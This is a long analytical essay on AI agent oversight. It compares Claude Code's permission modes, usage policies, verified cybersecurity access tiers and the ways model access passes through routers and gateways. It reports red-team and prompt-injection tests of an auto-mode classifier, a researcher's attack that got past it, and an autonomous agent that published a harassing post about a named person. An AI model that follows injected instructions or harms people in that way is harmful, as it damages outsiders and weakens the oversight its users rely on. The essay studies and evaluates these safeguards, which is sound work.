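Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, by having a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. The model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant a score of 7 or more on Anthropic's ten-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows in a production database. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was higher under manual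 approval at every level of severity.

This evidence has an advantage over the experiment because the users were doing their own work and had something to lose. But auto mode was still optional in May and June, so users who had turned it on may have differed from the rest in skill or in the kind of work they gave the agent. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which may leave out many companies with sensitive systems.

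The restriction to flagged sessions is harder to correct for. Suppose that, out of equal numbers of sessions, the safety systems flagged 1,000 under manual approval and 3,000 under auto mode. The published percentages would then mean 63 seriously harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode, making auto mode the more harmful of the two. There is no particular reason to think the systems flag auto mode three times as often. Still, judging the default requires the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode, because only harm per session, or per task completed, shows which mode is safer.

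Anthropic's comparison also covers manual approval as people actually used it, including their shortcuts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, which may explain some of its advantage. Anthropic could have suspended them in Manual mode too, but users would then have faced even more prompts.

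### Who had already left the default

Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, provides the best evidence on who stops using manual approval. It covers Claude Code sessions from a period when manual approval was the default, so users had to opt out to run the agent without it. The share of sessions run without any manual approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

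Anthropic thinks this reflects gradually building trust and users adjusting the product to their taste. Selection could also explain some of the pattern. The study counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted fewer approval prompts from the start.

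Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the usual reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also can't undo something the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

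Unattended work was growing well before the default changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The share of users with rules approving shell commands was also rising, by roughly five percentage points every five weeks according to the August figures. If Anthropic had left the default alone, manual approval would probably have kept declining as individual users opted out of it.

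A new default is least likely to reach users who had already opted out of the old one. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions because of a launch flag or a saved setting. Both override the default, so the change did not affect these sessions. It could only give their users a better alternative to switch to. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off all checks, and about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. If many individual users also choose auto mode over turning off checks, it will reduce risk in the sessions where risk is highest. Anthropic's 25% figure predates the new default, so checking whether this has happened requires the current share of sessions that start in bypassPermissions.

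### Deliberate attacks

A classifier also has to withstand people trying to get past it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions for Anthropic. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7% in a second test. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which makes it less likely that the company had merely patched the examples it was given.

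Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. Later in August, however, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a different kind of attack worked 80% of the time, as Willison (2026) relates in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The classifier contributed little even to the first result, because Anthropic's latest models followed the hidden instructions in only 0.09% of the same attacks on average with auto mode off and no other safeguards.

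Attackers matter for the choice of default because everyone in auto mode relies on much the same reviewer. Under manual approval, an attacker had to get past a different person each time. Most would have let the command through, but some would have stopped it, and one might have reported it. A method that reliably gets past the classifier should work in any session with a similar setup until Anthropic notices and fixes the flaw. But Anthropic can fix it for everyone at once, whereas nobody could make a million inattentive users attentive all at once.

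### What moved from users to Anthropic

Anthropic took over a veto that most users rarely exercised. Users rejected 3% of permission prompts, and the testers let through about six in seven dangerous commands. Careful users have the most to lose. Ines can return to Manual mode with a keypress or save it as her default, but only if she notices the change.

Anthropic's decision also let agents work unattended for longer, which suits the company because it earns more when people use them more. Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may reflect who adopted auto mode early. If the figures from flagged sessions hold more generally, harm per session fell by over 60%, and agents would have to do more than two and a half times as much risky work for total harm to return to its previous level.

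Runs are longer partly because auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on an answer. In February Anthropic had called such pauses an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The experiment with planted commands couldn't measure the loss of this oversight, since it covered only what happens once the agent has decided to act.

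In exchange, every session in auto mode goes through the same check, and Anthropic can change what it allows for everyone. It has already made one change that affects Ines and Paul. In March, the engineering post gave pushing directly to "main", usually the branch everyone builds from, as an example of what the classifier blocks. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed pushing to a project's default branch as allowed by default. Other rules still apply to what the push contains, and a project can protect the branch on its own server. If the maintainers of the shared library haven't done that, Paul's agent can now add a change that no person has read, whereas Manual mode would have shown him a prompt.

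He would probably have approved it. But under the old arrangement each maintainer decided for their own agent, and Ines would have refused. Auto mode allows the push for both of them unless one of them adds a rule. Anthropic may well be right that blocking such pushes was mostly a nuisance, since many people work alone on projects where nobody else depends on that branch. But shared projects that relied on a prompt as their only safeguard are worse off.

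The value of the common check also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the agents of 500 users each attempt one command like those in Anthropic's experiment. At the experiment's rates, 432 commands would run under manual approval and 55 under automatic review. If each command hurts one person, 377 fewer people are hurt under automatic review. But if a single command is enough to damage something everybody shares, automatic review doesn't prevent the damage, because 55 commands still run.

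## How to judge usage policies and verified access tiers

Claude Code's classifier stops a command before it runs. A usage policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with a model, and it mostly matters after the command has run, when the provider finds out and decides how to respond. Providers have therefore added access tiers for the uses that worry them most. Each tier has its own models and safeguards and is open only to customers who meet its conditions.

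### What the policies require of people who run agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require some human involvement when a model's output could seriously affect someone's life. They differ on which cases they cover and how much involvement they require.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. In eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and hiring, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone relies on it, and must have the authority to change it. The user must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. Some decisions wholly in that person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, don't need the review.

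When a machine could injure people, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The machine must also enforce its own limits on things like speed and force, whatever commands the model sends. Nobody has to approve each movement, so a delivery robot could steer itself along a busy pavement. On the scale Feng and colleagues proposed, the person in charge would be an observer with an emergency stop, so even this rule permits a lot of autonomy.

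In 2025 Anthropic applied these requirements only where a model's output reached consumers, and exempted dealings between businesses. They now cover anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation. ConductAtlas, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI counts transactions and submissions as actions, so the rule suits agents well. If an agent filed a visa application that nobody had read, the user would be in breach. But OpenAI doesn't define what a review involves or who is qualified to do one. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) sets a minimum age of 18 for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the user's behalf, and tells users not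 to automate stock trading.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest and shortest of the three texts. It forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment and healthcare, unless a human supervises them. The policy doesn't mention agents, which Google Cloud covers in separate terms. Under its *Gemini Enterprise* terms, the customer is "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything they do. ConductAtlas reports that Google Cloud extended its list of prohibited uses to AI agents in October 2026.

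These rules address some harm to outsiders. A job applicant has no say in how much freedom an employer gives its screening agent, but all three companies require a human to be involved in the hiring decision. The rules don't cover Paul, whose agent publishes unread code to a shared library. Software releases aren't on any of the lists of sensitive areas, and none of the three policies limits how long an agent may run, or how much it may do, before a person checks its work. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of banned behaviour, such as spamming emergency services, flooding servers with traffic and running fake accounts, but these are all wrong whether or not someone is watching the agent.

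The blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh is easier to classify. Anthropic forbids using its models to shame or harass people, and OpenAI forbids harassment and defamation. Under Anthropic's current policy, someone who ran such an agent on Claude would be responsible for the post even if they hadn't read it. This gives operators a reason to supervise their agents, but it would have done little for Shambaugh, because the post was already public and the agent's operator was anonymous.

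### Why enforcement leaves the first decision with the user

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes how the company typically enforces its usage policies. Automated systems and user reports flag possible violations, and staff may review them. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reverses its action if the appeal succeeds. For offences that warrant a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

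Anthropic can warn, throttle or suspend users, or terminate their access, but it notes that triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself mean that a user broke the rules. According to a Google help page with almost the same title as the company's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies violators and may restrict their use of its AI products, or their whole Google account, after repeated violations. Users can appeal.

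None of these descriptions includes the number of warnings, suspensions or successful appeals. Anyone assessing a policy should ask the provider for those counts and how long it usually takes to act, because a suspension an hour after the first violation prevents much more than one a month later.

Some violations are hard for a provider to see. Suppose an employer has Claude rank 200 job applicants, and a manager accepts the list without reading it. Anthropic may be able to see the request and the ranking, but any review by the manager happens in the employer's software, so careful and careless employers would look much the same to Anthropic. The difference matters because Anthropic's paid testers approved about six in seven of the dangerous commands they saw.

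A policy can still prevent harm by making people more careful beforehand. Take the earlier example of 500 users, each with a 1% chance of wrongly letting an agent do something harmful, and suppose a rule halves that chance. The probability that at least one of them does it falls only from 99.3% to 91.8%. But if each mistake hurts one person, the expected number of victims falls from 5 to 2.5. Suspensions also stop some people from repeating the mistake. Usage policies are therefore much more useful against small, repeated harms than against a single irreversible one.

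Halving the chance may also be optimistic, since a rule deters only people who realise that it applies to them.

OpenAI used to make the first decision itself. Developers who built an application on its models had to submit it and wait for approval. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making them wait, and two weeks later it stopped requiring registration and relied on monitoring for violations instead. These changes left the decision to developers. OpenAI still requires advance approval for a few purposes, including national security work and certain kinds of cybersecurity.

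### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

Daybreak is OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products. Its access tiers, which grew out of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, determine how readily OpenAI's models help with security work. Deciding how much to help is difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same things. For example, a defender may need a working attack to check that she has fixed a flaw in her own server.

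OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a known vulnerability in React, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for code to exploit it, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but still wouldn't attack a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a workflow for attacking a live server. OpenAI had trained this first Cyber model mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

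By late November 2026 there were three levels. This is how OpenAI set them out:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer with access to the model | Individuals, companies and governments, after approval | Approved business and enterprise organisations |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
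| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users in a Red-approved organisation | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a second approval |

The older GPT-5.5-Cyber remains available only to customers who already had it. The exception for Blue users in the third row is new. On 21 November OpenAI still applied Astra's standard safeguards to everyone with Blue access, but nine days later it no longer did. An assessment of a tier therefore needs a date, as does one of a permission mode.

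At every level, customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't resell it, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. Even after approval, someone has to switch Daybreak on for the request.

### An individual and a company apply

Suppose Lena, an independent researcher who looks for security flaws in open-source software, applies to OpenAI for verified access. She must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. She registers two secure ways of signing in, one of which must be a physical security key, and then verifies her identity. OpenAI switches off password sign-in for her account, and if she loses all her keys and recovery codes, she may never get back in. OpenAI can still turn her down, because it also considers the risk, what she wants to use the models for and how much she could contribute to security more broadly.

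If OpenAI approves her, she gets Blue. She can then choose GPT-6 Sol in Codex, turn on the Daybreak switch and ask for help analysing a piece of malware. If she forgets the switch, she gets the same refusals as everyone else. If she chooses GPT-6.2 Astra, the switch makes no difference. She can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says it has made exceptions for a few individuals.

Suppose a bank's security team wants Red. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it. OpenAI may ask about the bank's security expertise and the defensive work it plans to do. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Once the bank is approved, an owner of its account chooses which employees and internal API projects can use Daybreak. If the bank also runs a customer chatbot on OpenAI's models, it can't give the chatbot access to Daybreak. For GPT-6 Cyber, the bank needs a separate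 approval and must send its requests from internet addresses on an agreed list.

OpenAI therefore decides whether the bank gets access, and the bank decides which of its staff do. How far the tier reduces the number of deciders depends on how many people can turn Daybreak on, which may be many more than the number of approved organisations. Suppose 500 people want access and each has a 1% chance of making some serious mistake with it. If only 50 of them get access, the chance that at least one makes the mistake falls from 99.3% to 39.5%. But ten approved companies with 50 such employees each would bring the number back to 500.

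The checks may do less to improve the judgement of the people who pass them. Verification is good at excluding people who lie about who they are or why they want access, but honest people who are too optimistic can easily prove their identity. OpenAI's questions about expertise might filter out some of them, particularly among organisations. I still expect most of the reduction in risk to come from fewer people having access.

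### How Anthropic and Google divide access

Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI mostly keeps one name and changes how the model behaves when an approved user turns on a switch. If a company says its agent runs on GPT-6 Sol, you also need to ask which access tier it uses and whether the switch is on to know what the agent will refuse.

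Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that from April 2026 the company restricted its Mythos models to a small group of organisations that secure the world's most critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic later added Mythos 5 to its Claude Security product and announced plans to expand its verification scheme.

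That scheme had a single level of access until October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it now has three levels, starting with the models Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Fable isn't on the list, so a Fable customer who wants fewer refusals presumably has to apply for one of those models instead. Anthropic asks applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to security controls. Individuals can get only the Defense tier, much as Lena can get only Blue. An approved organisation then chooses which of its workspaces can use the programme, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains.

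Some requests stay off limits. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists writing ransomware and large-scale data theft among the uses that an ordinary application can't unlock. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from uses such as credential theft and malware deployment.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to a list of preferred defenders, including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. They get a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, inside agent software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

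### The tiers control hacking help, not autonomy

OpenAI's Daybreak changes which requests the model refuses, while the permission mode in Codex changes which actions wait for a person. OpenAI's conditions for Daybreak don't mention how long an agent may act unsupervised. A user who has never shown OpenAI any identification can still enable full access in Codex and let GPT-6 Sol work all night without asking them anything. A user with a verified identity and a hardware key may well read every command before it runs.

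None of these policies and programmes requires users to verify their identity before they give an agent more autonomy. The closest requirement is the minimum age for ChatGPT agent, which applies to the whole product, however closely the user supervises the agent.

Restricting a capability makes unsupervised agents somewhat safer, because an agent whose model won't write an exploit is less likely to break into someone's server. But it doesn't help prevent an agent from releasing faulty software, publishing a defamatory blog post or deleting a customer database, none of which takes hacking skill.

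Autonomy also becomes riskier once a user has passed the capability check. In OpenAI's React example, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a list of targets from a domain the user supplied. If an approved user types the wrong domain and nobody reads the list, the agent could attack a stranger's systems. An organisation with Red access should therefore set its own rules on permission modes, at least for work that involves live systems.

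A provider could restrict autonomy in a similar way. Anthropic could require a verified identity before Claude Code starts a session with its checks off. This rule might have made the operator behind the attack on Shambaugh easier to trace, if that person had used Claude Code. It would not make Paul more careful, so evidence that his agent runs in a sandbox or that someone else approves releases would be more useful than proof of his identity. The rule would also not cover customers who call the model from their own agent software.

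### Questions to ask about a tier

The answers below are for the two schemes with open applications.

| Question | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| What does it unlock? | Fewer refusals on security work; Red adds the Cyber models | Adjusted safeguards on security work, at three levels |
| What evidence does it demand? | From individuals, identity and a hardware key; from organisations, information about their expertise and intended work | Identity, a description of the work and an attestation to security controls |
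| Who can appeal? | Applicants can sometimes try again, but Support can't overturn a refusal | Approved users can report blocks they think are mistaken |
| How does the provider look for misuse after approval? | Monitoring, and blocks that remain in place | Monitoring, and blocks that remain in place |

Providers check some of an applicant's evidence and take the rest on trust. OpenAI can confirm technically that Lena's security key is a suitable model. An attestation is only the applicant's word, though a false one gives the provider grounds to withdraw access. Neither the key nor the attestation shows that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test, and that consent is often the difference between security work and crime.

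A scheme may allow appeals against blocked requests but not against refused applications, or the reverse. OpenAI says its support staff can't override the refusal of an individual's application or give details of the checks behind it, but they will look into a block that an approved user thinks is wrong. A third party has published what appears to be an e-mail in which Anthropic (2026) offers a customer a form for disputing a block and promises to review the specific block.

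The most specific account of monitoring comes from Google Cloud, which sells several companies' models. Its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* explains that Google logs every prompt and response for Claude Mythos and Fable and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google does the same for recent Opus and Sonnet models when a customer uses them under Anthropic's verification programme. Google and the model's provider run automated tools over the logs, and Google's staff may look at flagged prompts, contact the customer and eventually suspend access. Some customers can get an exemption from logging if the provider agrees.

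Google may log prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from human review by default, but those on the standard online terms are not. An assessment of a tier should therefore consider the customer's contract as well as the model.

Even a complete log of a user asking an agent to attack a server doesn't show whether the server's owner had agreed to the attack, so someone has to ask.

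### Wrongful refusals and prevented misuse

Judging whether a verified access tier is worth having requires knowing how many legitimate users it turns away and how much misuse it prevents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of their schemes include neither number. The available evidence is a handful of cases, nearly all about legitimate users being turned away.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes applying as an individual. He passed the identity check, but OpenAI's site still showed messages that it couldn't verify him or that his account was ineligible. Support told him it could do nothing. He says Anthropic's programme had accepted him instantly. Nobody has confirmed his report, and OpenAI may have had a reason it didn't disclose.

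OpenAI has admitted to one larger failure, a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault and removed Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told these users to apply again, without promising to approve them. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum thread from August, one user reports losing access overnight and then failing the new check. OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear whether the fault let in people who shouldn't have had access or only disrupted people who should. Either way, some users who relied on the tier for their work lost it without warning.

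Refusals can also have nothing to do with risk. OpenAI runs a separate identity check for organisations that use its API, and it lists expired documents, blurry photographs and mismatched details among the common reasons for failing. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

A made-up example shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them intend harm, and the reviewers turn away 90 of those. If the reviewers also refuse 5% of the honest applicants, they turn away 495 defenders, or 5.5 for every attacker turned away. That could be worthwhile if each attacker would have shut down a hospital, but not if most would have achieved little. The tradeoff is worse if the rejected attackers can find equally good help elsewhere, because the 495 defenders still lose out.

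A wrongful refusal can also harm other people. If Lena can't confirm a flaw in a widely used library, everyone who uses the library stays exposed for longer. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because OpenAI's refusal delays work that would have benefited many others. Lena can still use the standard models for tasks such as reviewing and patching code, so a wrongful refusal harms her less than losing her account would.

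On this evidence, the argument for tiers depends on how bad the worst misuse could be, since nobody has shown how much misuse tiers prevent. It is strongest for narrow permissions such as attacking live systems, where one mistake can hurt many outsiders and few people have a legitimate need. It is weaker for tasks such as analysing malware, which ordinary defenders do all the time. A provider's refusal also has less effect when another provider offers similar help. If the account of the researcher whom OpenAI refused is accurate, he already had such help from Anthropic, so the refusal decided only which company's model he would use.

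## How to trace access through the API, resellers and other companies' agent software

Lena, the security researcher, had to prove her identity to OpenAI before its models would help her analyse malware. But many people who use OpenAI's models have no account with the company. They use an app whose maker has one, or they buy access from a cloud platform or a model router, and OpenAI may never learn that they exist.

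To trace any such arrangement, it helps to ask which program carries out the agent's commands and whose account the provider sees. Permission prompts come from the program, since they are part of the agent software, while the account holder is the one the provider can warn or suspend. Both questions are necessary because a company can run Claude Code through an Amazon account, or connect its own program directly to Anthropic.

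### One model, four routes

Suppose Paul's agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models and is about to publish a new version of the shared library.

If someone uses Claude Code with their own Anthropic account, every control applies, from the model's training to the permission prompts. Anthropic can also trace the request to that account and suspend the account.

If Paul's employer has built its own agent on the API, the training and the server-side refusals still apply, but Claude Code's prompts and blocks do not. Anthropic still monitors the account, but it now belongs to the employer, so if 300 employees share it, Anthropic may see only one customer.

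The third route is a cloud platform, which sells other companies' models alongside its own services. Paul can run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, and he keeps the permission modes because he is still using Anthropic's software. Anthropic supports auto mode on these platforms only with some of its newer models, so the choice of model can again change who reviews the agent's commands.

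A customer who gets access through a cloud company has an account with that company, which can close it. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*, written during the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were both banning accounts they suspected of copying OpenAI's models. Providers can also offer access tiers through cloud companies. OpenAI, for example, offers Daybreak on Bedrock under separate model names and does not allow approved customers to resell it.

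The fourth route is a gateway or a router. A gateway forwards requests to the provider and usually adds services such as logs and spending limits, while a router also chooses among several companies' models. According to Cloudflare's *REST API*, customers of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, can call OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models without a key from any of them. They sign in and pay through Cloudflare, so Paul could use Claude without an Anthropic account. Cloudflare also offers caching, so it can answer a repeated request from a stored copy without sending the request to the provider.

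A gateway can also interfere with Claude Code's automatic review, which often happens on the server as part of the request to the model. If the gateway drops the request for review, Claude Code goes back to sending separate requests to the classifier. If the gateway cuts off the response or garbles the verdict, Claude Code denies the action. A badly configured gateway is therefore more likely to block the actions of Paul's agent than to let them through without review. This protects him only from a gateway's mistakes, because the separate classifier requests presumably pass through the same gateway, where a dishonest operator could tamper with them as well.

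### What the provider no longer sees

When people use a model through another company's software, the provider first loses track of who they are. OpenAI's partial solution is the safety identifier, a code that a customer's software can attach to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends these codes but doesn't require them. It advises customers to make each code by scrambling the user's e-mail address or user number, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names.

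Suppose a company sells a research assistant to 10,000 people, and one of them keeps asking about dangerous pathogens. If the company sends OpenAI an identifier for each user, OpenAI can block that one person. If it doesn't, OpenAI first returns an error and warns the company. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole company's access to the model. This would punish the other 9,999 users, but it gives the company a strong reason to send identifiers.

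Blocking one identifier works only if the company stops that person from opening a new account. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block stays in place. OpenAI describes the blocks as a response to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so they wouldn't affect someone whose agent carelessly publishes faulty software.

OpenAI has better information about the developers who hold its API accounts. When OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that wanted its latest models, the research firm Forrester wrote in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that it expected developers to have to show government-issued photo ID and prove that they worked for the organisation. It also expected OpenAI to tie each developer to a single organisation. These checks help OpenAI find whoever built the research assistant,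 but they don't identify any of its 10,000 users.

The provider also knows less about what people use the model for. An instruction to delete every customer record from before 2023 could be routine maintenance or the destruction of evidence. In a provider's own product, the rest of the conversation may show which it is. On the API, the provider sees only what the customer's software sends, which may be one step of a job that the software has divided among several companies' models. OpenAI passes this problem to its customers through its *Business terms*, which forbids them to let their end users break OpenAI's policies. The customer is often better placed to judge, since it may know that the records belong to someone who is suing the company, but it may also be the one trying to destroy the evidence.

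Finally, the provider doesn't see what happens between one model call and the next. When the model requests a command, the customer's software either runs it immediately or asks someone first, then usually includes the result in its next message to the model. The provider can read the command and its result without knowing whether anyone approved the command. A 20-second gap could mean that Paul was reading the command or that the upload was slow.

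This gap matters more than the other two for the unilateralist's curse because it hides the decision to delegate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where people use them, inside and outside OpenAI. Such monitoring could catch an agent attacking a server, even on the API, but it would be much less useful against Paul's unread release.

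### Independent agent software

Customers can avoid a provider's defaults by writing their own agent software or installing someone else's. OpenClaw, for example, is open-source, so anyone can read and change how it handles permissions. The person who runs it chooses the models, connects the accounts and decides what the agent may do on its own.

The agent that published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh ran on OpenClaw and used models from several providers. Each provider could have trained its model to refuse to write such a post, blocked the request on its servers, or closed the operator's account afterwards. None of them could have made OpenClaw show the operator the post before publishing it. Closing one account might not have achieved much, since the operator could have kept using the other providers' models.

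Providers have some commercial influence over independent software. A subscription to a provider's own product usually costs a fixed amount per month, while API customers pay for what they use. If a provider doesn't let people run OpenClaw on a subscription, they need an API key, and running an agent all night may become expensive. Some users would give up or run it less. But those who stayed would keep the same permission settings and would tend to be the people who valued an unsupervised agent most, so a higher price may not remove the most overoptimistic users.

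Independent software can be stricter than the provider's. Paul's employer, for example, could require two people to approve every release, which is stricter than any of Claude Code's defaults. A provider that pushed all its customers into its own product would remove careful arrangements like this along with reckless ones. So it's worth reading an agent's approval rules before counting its independent software as a gap.

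### OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a rule for services that let third parties "directly access OpenAI models". Since 20 November, anyone who operates such a service has needed OpenAI's review and approval. A business doesn't need approval merely because its app uses a model to power the app's own features.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services have a continuing duty to apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address what they find and align their enforcement. OpenAI gives model routers and AI gateways as examples of such services.

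*OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains the reasoning behind the rule. It says OpenAI divides its protections into those it trains into a model and those that depend on the systems and people around the model. The trained protections go wherever the model goes, but a router can weaken monitoring and investigation, which are of the second kind, by mixing many people's requests under one key. The rule is an attempt to make routers rebuild the second kind of protection.

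Huxiu takes aligned enforcement to mean that a user banned by one service must not get access through another. If so, the rule addresses a version of the unilateralist's curse among the routers. Suppose ten routers independently judge whether to serve someone who is dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting him. The chance that at least one accepts him is 65%. If all ten follow a single, equally reliable decision, the chance falls to 10%. But a wrongful ban then also applies at all ten, and the person has no other way to get OpenAI's models.

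Shared bans also require each service to recognise the banned person. A scrambled identifier lets OpenAI tell one router's customers apart, but another router may give the same customer a different code. Protecting users' identities more carefully therefore makes a ban harder to enforce across services.

One of Huxiu's examples is b.ai, a router that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. It had more than two million users by early July and handled 18.69 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a day at its peak. Users can sign in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. A service can investigate and close an anonymous account, but it can't easily recognise the owner if they come back. Huxiu's conclusion that b.ai must change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models may therefore go too far.

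OpenAI's decision to approve or reject a router can affect many people. OpenRouter, which Huxiu considers the best placed to pass the review, offers more than 300 models and, according to a report from the investment firm a16z cited by Huxiu, has over five million developers as users. Not all of them use OpenAI's models, but wrongly rejecting a service of that size could still interrupt a lot of legitimate work, and wrongly approving one would leave many users with weaker protection than OpenAI intended.

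The rule exempts a travel app that uses GPT-6 Sol to plan holidays but covers a website that sells access to GPT-6 Sol itself. Other cases are unsettled. One is a programming tool in which users choose the model and can ask it for anything. Another is OpenClaw, which probably needs no approval when people run it on their own computers with their own keys, because nobody is then operating a service that gives them access.

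Little may change for cloud platforms. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) says that existing agreements, including any express permissions in them, continue to apply, and a platform that already sells OpenAI's models presumably has such an agreement. Huxiu thinks OpenAI could still require a router that buys its access through one of these platforms to get approval.

OpenAI has also given little detail about how it will handle disputes. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has promised consistent, proportionate enforcement based on documented behaviour, and that it will reconsider a restriction if the service resolves the original concern. Anyone who depends on a router should ask whether it has approval and what would happen to their agents if the router lost that approval.

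None of the published duties covers how much an agent may do without approval. A router could investigate every complaint, send an identifier with every request and share every ban while serving thousands of agents that run with all permission checks off. OpenAI may address this in the safeguards it demands during a review, but users can't rely on that.

### Anthropic's rule on regions and ownership

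Anthropic's rule of the same autumn depends on where a customer is and who owns it. Anthropic announced the rule on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November, according to the news site EconoTimes (*Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026). The rule bars the use of Claude in regions Anthropic doesn't support. It also bars any organisation that is headquartered or legally registered in such a region, or in which people or organisations there own or control a majority stake. Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy.

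Suppose investors in an unsupported region buy 60% of Paul's employer. Everyone at the company then loses access to Claude, including colleagues who read every command, even if none of them works in that region. If the investors bought only 40% and didn't control the company in some other way, it could keep its access.

The rule, as EconoTimes describes it, has no approval process for routers. But an intermediary that wanted to apply it properly would have to know who owns its customers and keep checking, since companies can change hands. A cloud platform with signed contracts may be able to do this, but a router that has only an e-mail address and a card number usually can't, and one that takes anonymous payments has even less information.

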